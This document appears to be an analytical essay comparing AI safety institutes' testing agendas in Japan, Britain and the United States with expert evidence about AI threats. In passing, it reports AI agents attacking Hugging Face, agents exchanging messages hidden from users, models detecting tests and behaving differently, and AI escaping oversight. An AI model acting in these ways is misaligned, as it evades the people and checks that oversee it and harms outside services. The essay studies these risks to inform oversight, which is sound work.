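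NII-LLMC (2025), the language-model research centre at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, presented 12 draft categories for the national benchmark project. Several resemble topics in the survey, including bias, information leaks, false information, illegal or unethical misuse, and risks from conversations with AI. This is weak evidence that the survey influenced the project, because anyone listing AI risks in 2025 would probably have included these topics, and the centre presented its list before the survey was public.

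For the project's later work on agents, the test questions came from other sources. In *セキュリティ_エージェントモデル分科会の取り組み（エージェント）*, 大塚, 築地 and 長谷川 (2026) describe how their group selected English test data from earlier research and sorted it using a list of the ten main security risks for language model applications, published by OWASP, an international software security organisation. Specialists then adjusted the Japanese translations, and the group compared how real models answered in the two languages. This is a sensible way to start, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but grant it in Japanese. Because the data came from earlier English-language research, the first test questions reflect threats that researchers abroad had thought of.

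The July 2026 guide is the most important case because the Japan AI Safety Institute had said that the survey would inform its revision. According to the guide's overview, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026), staff collected more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 documents on AI agents. They sorted these by where in the system the problem arises and by the resulting harm, then matched them to existing evaluation perspectives or created new ones.

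One passage in the guide may draw on the survey, but it is at least as likely to draw on other interviews. In it, the Japan AI Safety Institute cites "recent interviews and desk research" for the warning that agents may take people's jobs, weaken their abilities through overreliance and leave them lonelier. The survey also combined interviews with desk research, and its 12 topics included employment and overreliance. But the passage is specifically about agents, and the institute says elsewhere in the guide that it interviewed experts on agents for this revision.

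Even if the passage came from the survey, it led to few tests. The closest question for testers is whether an agent tells users that it is an AI system and that people can become emotionally dependent on such systems. No question covers jobs. In an appendix, the entry headed "weakening of personal relationships" describes lost jobs, apparently because of an editing mistake, so a reader looking for either subject could easily miss it.

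The guide's scope explains much of this, since it still concentrates on direct effects on users and connected systems. The institute considers indirect effects only for agents, where appropriate. The guide says that evaluating wider social effects is important but needs further study, because experts in Japan and abroad are still debating how to do it. Testing one chatbot also cannot show whether AI is widening inequality across Japan.

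New technology has influenced Japan's tests much more visibly than the survey has. The institute revised its guide in 2025 because large companies had begun to support images, and in 2026 because agents were spreading. Politicians have also reacted to new models. The news report *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* describes a cabinet decision to strengthen the institute considerably after the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and growing concern about cyberattacks.

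Revising tests whenever a new kind of product appears can help an institute spot new threats. The guide of 7 July 2026 lists, among the risks from agents, agents exchanging messages that users can't see and attacking outside services. OpenAI's agents did both that month, when they broke into Hugging Face. A survey based mostly on news could hardly have found this threat in 2025. But an institute that takes this approach may neglect older harms that are still growing, such as the sexual images of children that the survey's interviewees described.

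### Four kinds of test in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute starts from a threat scenario and picks a test according to what it still needs to know. Its 2025 research agenda describes four main kinds, which a voice fraud investigation could use as follows:

| Kind of test | Question it answers | Possible use for voice fraud | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tasks | Can the model do this step by itself? | The model looks for the person who approves payments at each of 50 invented companies | Can underestimate what a skilled user would achieve |
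| Probing by specialists | What can a knowledgeable person get from the model? | A fraud investigator spends a day working with it | Slow, and depends on the specialist |
| Graded answers to criminal requests | Will the model help, and is its help any good? | Graders score its answers to 200 requests for help with a scam | Real criminals may ask for other things |
| Comparison of people with and without AI | Does the model change what people achieve? | Two groups write scripts, and staff at a firm judge which are convincing | Expensive, and soon out of date |

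The institute uses automated tasks most, because it can run them on every new model and compare the results. In early 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests for cyber misuse, according to the agenda. The agenda gives 50 tasks for a model's ability to copy itself across the internet, but Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025), who built these tests at the institute, describe 86 tasks in 20 groups in *RepliBench*. Such counts need careful reading, because a total can rise when testers cover a new ability or when they write three versions of an old task.

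In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that it had tested more than 30 advanced models in two years. The models of late 2025 completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, compared with roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Once models can complete nearly all the tasks in a set, the set no longer shows which model is more dangerous, so the institute has to keep writing harder tasks.

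Failures are harder to interpret than successes. If a model fails a task 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, by the usual 95% standard. Even a 5% success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying, because 20 independent attempts give a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of at least one success. A hacker who can keep trying unnoticed therefore has a much better chance than a fraudster who gets one try at deceiving a suspicious finance director. Testers need to know the threat scenario to decide how many failures are reassuring.

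Specialists can find out whether a model failed an automated test for an unimportant reason. For example, if the model understood the problem but gave its answer in the wrong format, a specialist would ask again. Specialists also notice dangerous abilities that nobody wrote a task for. However, their results are hard to compare, since a model may look more dangerous than its predecessor only because a better hacker tested it.

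For criminal requests, the refusal rate alone can be misleading. Suppose testers send 200 requests to each of two models. Model A refuses 150 and answers 50, but only 10 of its answers would be useful to a criminal. Model B refuses 180 and answers 20, all of them useful. Model B refuses more often but gives twice as many useful answers. Graders therefore need to judge how useful the answers are as well as count refusals.

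*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), written partly by researchers at the British institute, applies this idea to agents. It has 110 harmful tasks, or 440 counting variations, in 11 categories that include fraud, cybercrime and harassment. An agent gets a high score only if it agrees to a task and carries out the steps competently. In tests, leading models often complied with harmful requests even when nobody tried to get around their safeguards.

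Institutes can also run these tests in sequence. If automated tasks and specialists both indicate that a model can't do the step that holds criminals back, the institute can wait for the next model. If the model can do it, the graded requests show whether its safeguards prevent it from helping. If it does help, a comparison of people with and without AI shows whether the help makes any difference. The comparison comes last because recruiting volunteers takes months, while a model might fail the first automated task in an afternoon.

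Japan's guides are mainly for companies that want to check their own products, while the British institute investigates threats across many companies' models. This partly explains why threat scenarios are much more visible in the British tests. The British and Japanese institutes both belong to an international network that runs joint exercises, and the Japan AI Safety Institute reports that these included work on testing models in different languages.

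### Which research experts would put first

Institutes also have to decide which methods to improve. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, offered advice based on a survey of 53 specialists, who rated 105 areas of research on the reliability and security of AI. They scored importance (how much a solution would reduce the risk of severe harm) separately from tractability (how much progress researchers could expect to make with more resources). Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned evaluating dangerous capabilities.

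Scoring importance and tractability separately helps an institute consider both how serious a problem is and how much its own work could achieve. Suppose experts give research on preventing extreme concentration of power 4.8 out of 5 for importance and 2.0 for tractability, and give research on testing models for hacking skills 4.0 for each. If the institute multiplies the scores, hacking tests rank higher, at 16 to 9.6, although the experts consider concentration of power more important.

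The survey's strong results for evaluations are therefore weak evidence about which threats are worst. Researchers know how to write a new set of hacking tasks and can finish it within a year, but they may have much less idea how to make an AI system's goals reliably safe. Specialists may also favour the kind of research they do themselves. The survey covered only 53 of them, so small differences between areas mean little. It is better evidence that evaluation research was a practical use of money in 2025.

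The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from a conference in Singapore that April, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions and leading AI companies. A planning committee wrote a draft based on the *International AI Safety Report*, then revised it to reflect points of broad agreement after participants commented in writing and in person. The document does not rank its topics because nobody scored them.

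It divides research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling systems after their release. The first area includes better ways to measure AI's effects, more precise and repeatable tests, and support for outside auditors. Both groups of experts thus wanted more work on evaluation. They used different methods but probably had some of the same literature in mind.

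The participants also looked for research that rivals could share. Competing aircraft makers exchange safety information because a crash damages confidence in all of them, and AI companies and governments might cooperate on tests for similar reasons. This approach can bring together people who would never agree on a ranking of threats, but it favours topics that nobody strongly objects to. Such a meeting is unlikely to produce a sensitive test, like one that would reveal how well a government's own models can attack foreign networks, even if that test is badly needed.

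Neither exercise gives an institute a test programme. Even if "evaluation of cyber capabilities" ranks highly, officials still need a threat scenario to choose between testing whether a model can help an amateur write fraudulent emails and testing whether it can help a state attack a power grid. These tests require different tasks and different testers.

### A trial that changed the evidence on biology

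Biological weapons are near the top of many governments' lists of AI threats, partly because AI models do very well on written tests of biology. A model that scores well may still not make its user competent in a laboratory, where people spill things, contaminate samples and misread instructions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

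Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups, one that could use AI models and one that had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, participants worked on five laboratory tasks, including a core set that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a more favorable measure of success after seeing the results.

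Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be chance, and no individual task showed a statistically significant difference either.

The trial found no significant difference, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6% to 12%, a trial of this size would have produced a significant result only about a quarter of the time. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed the usual standard for significance.

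The researchers later combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. People in the AI group also seemed to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. The researchers concluded that the models gave at most a modest benefit and did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed difficult procedures.

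The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could answer biology questions like an expert without making a novice work like one. A government whose threat model had assumed otherwise should lower its estimate of how much those models helped untrained people, and give less weight to written tests when it estimates the danger. It should probably spend more on laboratory studies, which measure the step that seems to have held the novices back.

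Dropping biological weapons from the list would be a mistake, because an epidemic could kill millions of people. The trial also covered only novices. Trained biologists already have the practical skills that the participants lacked, so they might benefit more from an AI system's advice, or might hardly need it. The researchers would need to run another trial with trained biologists to find out.

The results are even weaker evidence about newer models. AI companies have released considerably more capable ones since the summer of 2025, and users have had more practice with them. A newer model might be better at working out why an experiment failed, which could help a novice recover from mistakes. But some of the difficulty is manual skill, which better advice may not improve much. The trial can't show which matters more, so it doesn't prove that current models are safe or give us reason to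 assume they are dangerous.

The results were published about six months after the laboratory work ended, so an institute that waits for such a trial on every new model will always be assessing an old one. It could instead use quick automated tests to decide when another trial is worth the cost. For example, it might repeat the experiment when a model is much better than its predecessors at diagnosing failed laboratory work. Setting that condition in advance would help keep the decision from depending on alarming headlines or tight budgets. The 2025 results would then serve as the baseline if the new participants were similar and had the same tasks and the same amount of time.

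## Do safety agendas follow the evidence about threats?

AI safety institutes test heavily for some of the threats that experts rate highest and hardly at all for others. The Delphi panel of 272 experts thought that five AI risks would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even if governments and companies took practical steps against them. Institutes have large programmes that test for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. They do very little testing for the other three: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

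This doesn't prove that the institutes have chosen badly, because only 34 experts rated environmental harm, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel how easy each risk would be to reduce. But an institute that leaves out three of the five should have a reason, and the usual reasons vary in strength.

### Five risks and the attention they get

American federal documents have a similar gap. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the Delphi results with 684 laws, bills, orders and other federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026. Three of the team had also run the Delphi study. The team counted how many documents mentioned each risk and how many covered it in detail, which usually meant at least a paragraph on specific measures.

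| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Work by institutes | Federal documents that mention it (in detail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | British tests of hacking, autonomy and self-copying | 123 (40) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | More than 80 British automated cyber tests; American work on chemistry | 112 (48) |
| Environmental harm | 12% | A topic in Japan's survey, with no test | 38 (2) |
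| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | Topics in Japan's survey; British research on who uses AI and how | 36 (7) |
| Power centralization | 11% | No test; the EU code tells companies to consider it | 21 (1) |

The counts are approximate because a language model classified the documents. They also measure attention rather than protection. The collection mostly leaves out general laws, such as competition law or a clean-air rule that limits a data centre's gas turbines. Hung and colleagues warn that a risk that few documents cover may still be well governed by other means.

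Some threats within the security field get little attention too. Only 38 documents mention AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes, although the panel gave that risk about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures. The same number mention environmental harm. Nine mention risks from interacting AI systems, and one of those covers them in detail. The collection ends six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face together.

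More documents cover fraud (160) than any of the five risks in the table. But only 20% of these mention finance, a sector that experts rated extremely vulnerable to fraud. In the voice fraud case, the grandmother's bank has the last chance to stop the transfer, so a document that covers the scam but not banks omits a useful place to intervene, unless ordinary banking rules already deal with such scams.

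### What public tests cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the EU's code lists. They then decided which abilities and tendencies contribute to each of the code's four compulsory risks.

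| Compulsory risk | Questions | Share of all questions | What the questions test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Mostly factual errors and bias; 642 test manipulation or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | Mostly harmful or illegal tendencies; 17 test relevant knowledge |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Mostly illegal tendencies; 31 test hacking |
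| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Mostly knowledge of ethical theories |

Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, are about manipulation or deception itself. Manipulation looks more thoroughly tested than that because questions on other subjects also count towards it. A history question counts, for example, because a wrong answer could mislead someone.

The low figures for the other three risks are also misleading. Prandi and colleagues chose mostly general benchmarks and left out specialist ones, including a biology test that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. They found no questions on whether a model can copy itself, but the British institute has 86 tasks that test this. The study is therefore poor evidence about what institutes test, though it is good evidence that a company can't satisfy the EU's code with general benchmarks alone.

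A newer project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), shows that public tests exist for all four of the EU's risks. Its system, built on the British institute's testing software, runs 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The team picked the benchmarks it thought gave the clearest evidence for each risk. Because it started from the EU's list, it had no reason to look for tests of unemployment or concentrated power.

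Researchers who study social harms have left out some of the same subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. It covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. It excluded the British institute's reports, which concerned matters such as biosecurity. It also excluded inequality and concentration of authority, because these depend on how people use a model. None of the three studies covers tests for two of the panel's five risks.

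Most safety benchmarks also test only known risks, using prepared questions. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 170 (81%) do this, and just two look for unforeseen risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points out that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Benchmark scores can't settle which threat deserves more work either. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 rely mainly on pass or fail, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Yu and colleagues suggest at least multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. In their example, a model called Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of requests about violence or extremism and 85% of sexual ones, so violence looks like the slightly bigger problem. But sexual requests made up 5.9%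 of real conversations and violent ones 0.8%:

Violence or extremism: 19.4% × 0.79% ≈ 1.5 answers per 1,000 requests

Sexual content: 15.2% × 5.93% ≈ 9 answers per 1,000 requests

Sexual content is therefore about six times as common in the model's answers. The paper's table has the opposite order, apparently because two results were swapped. Even the corrected figures don't measure how much harm each answer does.

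### Why some threats go untested

One explanation is that testers can't detect some harms by examining a single model. Concentrated power is a clear example, because it depends on who owns the models. Unemployment is a partial example, since a test can show that a model processes invoices well but not whether employers will dismiss their clerks.

Cyber tests have a similar limitation, though. A model that solves a hacking task in a laboratory has not harmed anyone, but the British institute treats the result as a sign that one step of an attack has become easier. It could treat results on office tasks the same way. If the best models went from completing 20% of a payroll clerk's tasks to 80% in a year, a labour ministry would want to know, even without a forecast of how many clerks would lose their jobs.

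The explanation is weakest for environmental harm, because developers can measure electricity use and used to report much more about it. Reuel and colleagues scored the detail in developers' reports from 0 to 3. The average score for environmental impact fell from 2.0 for five models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.27 for 22 models released in the same quarter of 2025. An employee of one developer told the team that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies preferred to report nothing.

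Outside testers can't easily replace those reports. Suppose they find that a model uses half a watt-hour per answer. At two billion answers a day, that comes to 365 gigawatt-hours a year, but only the developer knows how many answers the model gives. The pollution also depends on where the data centres get their power, and some operators won't disclose where the centres are.

Institutes' mandates are another possible explanation, since the American institute's instructions start from national security and the British institute favours threats to national security. Japan is a useful check because its institute's mandate covers economic and social harms. Its evaluation guide includes fairness and privacy, as one would expect from a broad mandate. But the guide has no question about jobs, and the institute says methods for evaluating wider social effects need more study. Mandates therefore seem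 to explain the neglect of bias fairly well, while the difficulty of measurement better explains the neglect of unemployment.

Companies have no national security mandate, yet they mostly track the same few threats as governments. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a typical company's safety plan covers two to four areas from a list of cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Most companies don't explain what they leave out, but OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, including that the harm must be measurable, severe, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A slow rise in unemployment would be hard to fit under the last criterion. But companies and governments have influenced each other's lists, so their agreement is only modest evidence against the mandate explanation.

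Critics also suspect that institutes avoid subjects that would embarrass the companies they depend on for access. An institute without legal powers has an obvious reason to be tactful about a developer's market power or electricity use. But institutes also publish results that companies may dislike, such as evidence that their models can help hackers, and no company is publicly known to have withdrawn access over an institute's choice of subject. The more likely problem is that companies agree to share their models but not the accounts, customer lists or electricity bills that an institute would need for most work on economic or environmental harm.

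The clearest recent threat to the British institute's access came in September 2026, when the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount. Access resumed after 17 days. The institute also belongs to a British ministry, and ministers can change its remit. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path between the AI powers as demands for regulation grow. Politics could easily interrupt the institute's work, though none of this shows that anyone altered a test result.

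Secrecy is the weakest explanation for the gap between safety agendas and the evidence. The British institute says it can't publish all of its methods and aims, so its full programme is larger than its public one. The unpublished work probably concerns hacking and weapons, where publication could help an attacker, in which case counting it would widen the gap. A government might also have a secret study of AI and unemployment, though it would have less reason to hide one. The main problem with secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether the institute divides its effort sensibly between, say, cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

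### Better tools for some harms

Defenders of the institutes can fairly answer the whole comparison by saying that technical safeguards on models can't resolve the structural causes of inequality and concentrated power. Saeri and colleagues make this point themselves, and say those causes belong to competition policy, labour protections and the design of institutions. One of their experts described power centralization as self-reinforcing, because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to profit from it.

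A competition authority can block a merger between a chip maker and an AI developer, a labour ministry can pay for retraining, and a planning authority can refuse a data centre that would drain the local water supply. An AI safety institute can do none of these things. A benchmark for "concentration of power" might lead ministers to believe, wrongly, that someone was dealing with the problem.

This reply depends on the other authorities doing the work and having powers that fit the problem. Competition law deals with companies that harm rivals or customers, and is much less useful against a government that uses AI to watch its opponents and replace officials who might refuse an order. Existing agencies may also react late, because they tend to work from statistics about what has already happened. A labour ministry that learns of a change from the unemployment figures has lost a year or more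 to prepare.

Institutes could help here without taking over the policy. Their staff see new models early and know how quickly abilities are improving, so they could tell a labour ministry which kinds of work the next models are likely to do well. The ministry's economists could then estimate the effect on jobs. The two groups could start from the British government's 2026 scenarios, which already treat job losses as a separate subject.

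### What changed priorities in 2025 and 2026

If agendas followed the evidence closely, a new survey or test result would usually come before a change in priorities. In 2025 and 2026, politics, a new model and an incident all prompted changes, but no survey of threats clearly did.

Politics mattered more than evidence when the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, less than five months after a new president took office. Neither government pointed to new evidence that bias had become less harmful.

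*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that several institutes have put "security" in their names, and that governments became more interested in such institutes just as large technology companies were cutting back their own safety work. In Britain, at least, the institute's agenda changed less than one might expect from its new name. In 2025 the agenda still included manipulation, emotional dependence on chatbots and the resilience of society, and the institute's work on crime brought it closer to harms that ordinary people experience.

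In June 2026, Japan's government published a draft revision of its national AI plan, only six months after adopting the original. The revision followed the arrival of more capable models, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026). Anthropic reports that one of these models, its own Claude Mythos, can find thousands of previously unknown software flaws and use them in attacks with little human guidance. The draft calls for stronger defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, checks on important government systems, and a larger role for Japan's AI safety institute in evaluating advanced models.

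The institute's survey had covered cyberattacks eight months earlier, but one of the two security vendors it interviewed had not seen attacks become dramatically more sophisticated. Mythos was stronger evidence of what attackers might soon be able to do, and the government was right to act on it without waiting for another survey. But the evidence came from the model's developer, so the plan to strengthen the institute matters as much as the new defences. The draft also supports technology for detecting AI-made disinformation, another topic in the survey, though nothing shows that the survey prompted this.

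Britain's measures of October 2026 followed both an incident and growing political pressure. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On 9 September a researcher announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk then surged, helped by company leaders who called for a slowdown. Later that month several heads of state called for control of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded with *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), which urged immediate limits on using AI to improve AI.

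The measures resemble those a government might adopt after an incident. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond when AI agents cause a serious incident, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government also planned to consider how organisations should report near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, and how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human oversight. Much of this was still a promise to explore options. The firmest commitment was to expand the use of AI in the government's own cyber defences, after two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses.

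The British institute's warning in November rested mainly on its staff's judgment of where AI development was heading. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November, the institute's two directors discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), they wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

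The directors said they were "highly uncertain" about their main conclusion, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The prime minister quoted this caution to a parliamentary committee the next day, but he also said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, adds that he had asked the institute to publish the letter.

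The letter probably affected what the government said more than what it spent. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The prime minister was also responding to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. Its speed and nature suggested to him that the attackers had used AI, but investigators had not finished their work.

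The Delphi results give some support to the letter's subject, because the panel's definition of dangerous capabilities includes the ability to develop AI. But the panel gave AI systems that pursue their own goals only a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took practical measures, lower than its figures for unemployment and environmental harm. The panel answered in 2025, before most of the progress that worried the directors. The government reasonably gave more weight to newer evidence, but an updated survey would show whether experts outside the institute had also changed their minds.

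### The argument over the security focus

Critics think a narrow focus makes people less safe overall. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if the field limits itself to future catastrophes, or to problems that engineers can solve, it will neglect other useful research and exclude experts who know how to prevent harm. An expert on workplace discrimination, for example, may never get to advise the government on AI safety.

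The same paper argues that catastrophic and ordinary harms have much in common. For example, software that copies a grandson's voice to steal $4,000 could also copy a general's voice to send a false order, and the bank clerk's experience of stopping the fraud might help an army prevent the false order. An institute that studied only the false order would not learn from that experience.

Some catastrophes may also develop slowly. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a hostile takeover by AI systems, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society. Lost jobs, poorer learning and unequal access to AI could divide people further until the political system can no longer cope with a crisis. The paper doesn't ask researchers to stop studying sudden catastrophes, and it gives the main argument for studying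 them, which is that nothing else has such high stakes.

Defenders add that a government institute should do what nobody else can. Universities and labour ministries already employ economists who can study unemployment, but very few organisations have the security clearance, specialists and early access to find out whether an unreleased model would help someone make a nerve agent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain's institute to take on some new work, such as helping companies that check AI systems, but warn against overstretching its technical staff. If the institute moved a quarter of its 200 staff to social questions, its social and technical work might both be mediocre.

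Events in 2026 also strengthened the defenders' case. AI agents attacked an outside company, and the prime minister said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. An institute that had given up its hacking tests to study energy use would have been badly prepared. But sudden attacks are much easier to notice than harms that accumulate slowly, so a year of alarming incidents can't show that slower threats are smaller.

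The defenders are more convincing about institutes than about governments. An institute can reasonably specialise in weapons, hacking and loss of control, but the critics' objection still applies to a government that treats the institute's list as its complete list of AI threats. A minister who wants to keep the institute's agenda narrow should be able to name the department that is tracking how many clerks AI has replaced, and the one that would notice if a single company came to control most of the country's AI.
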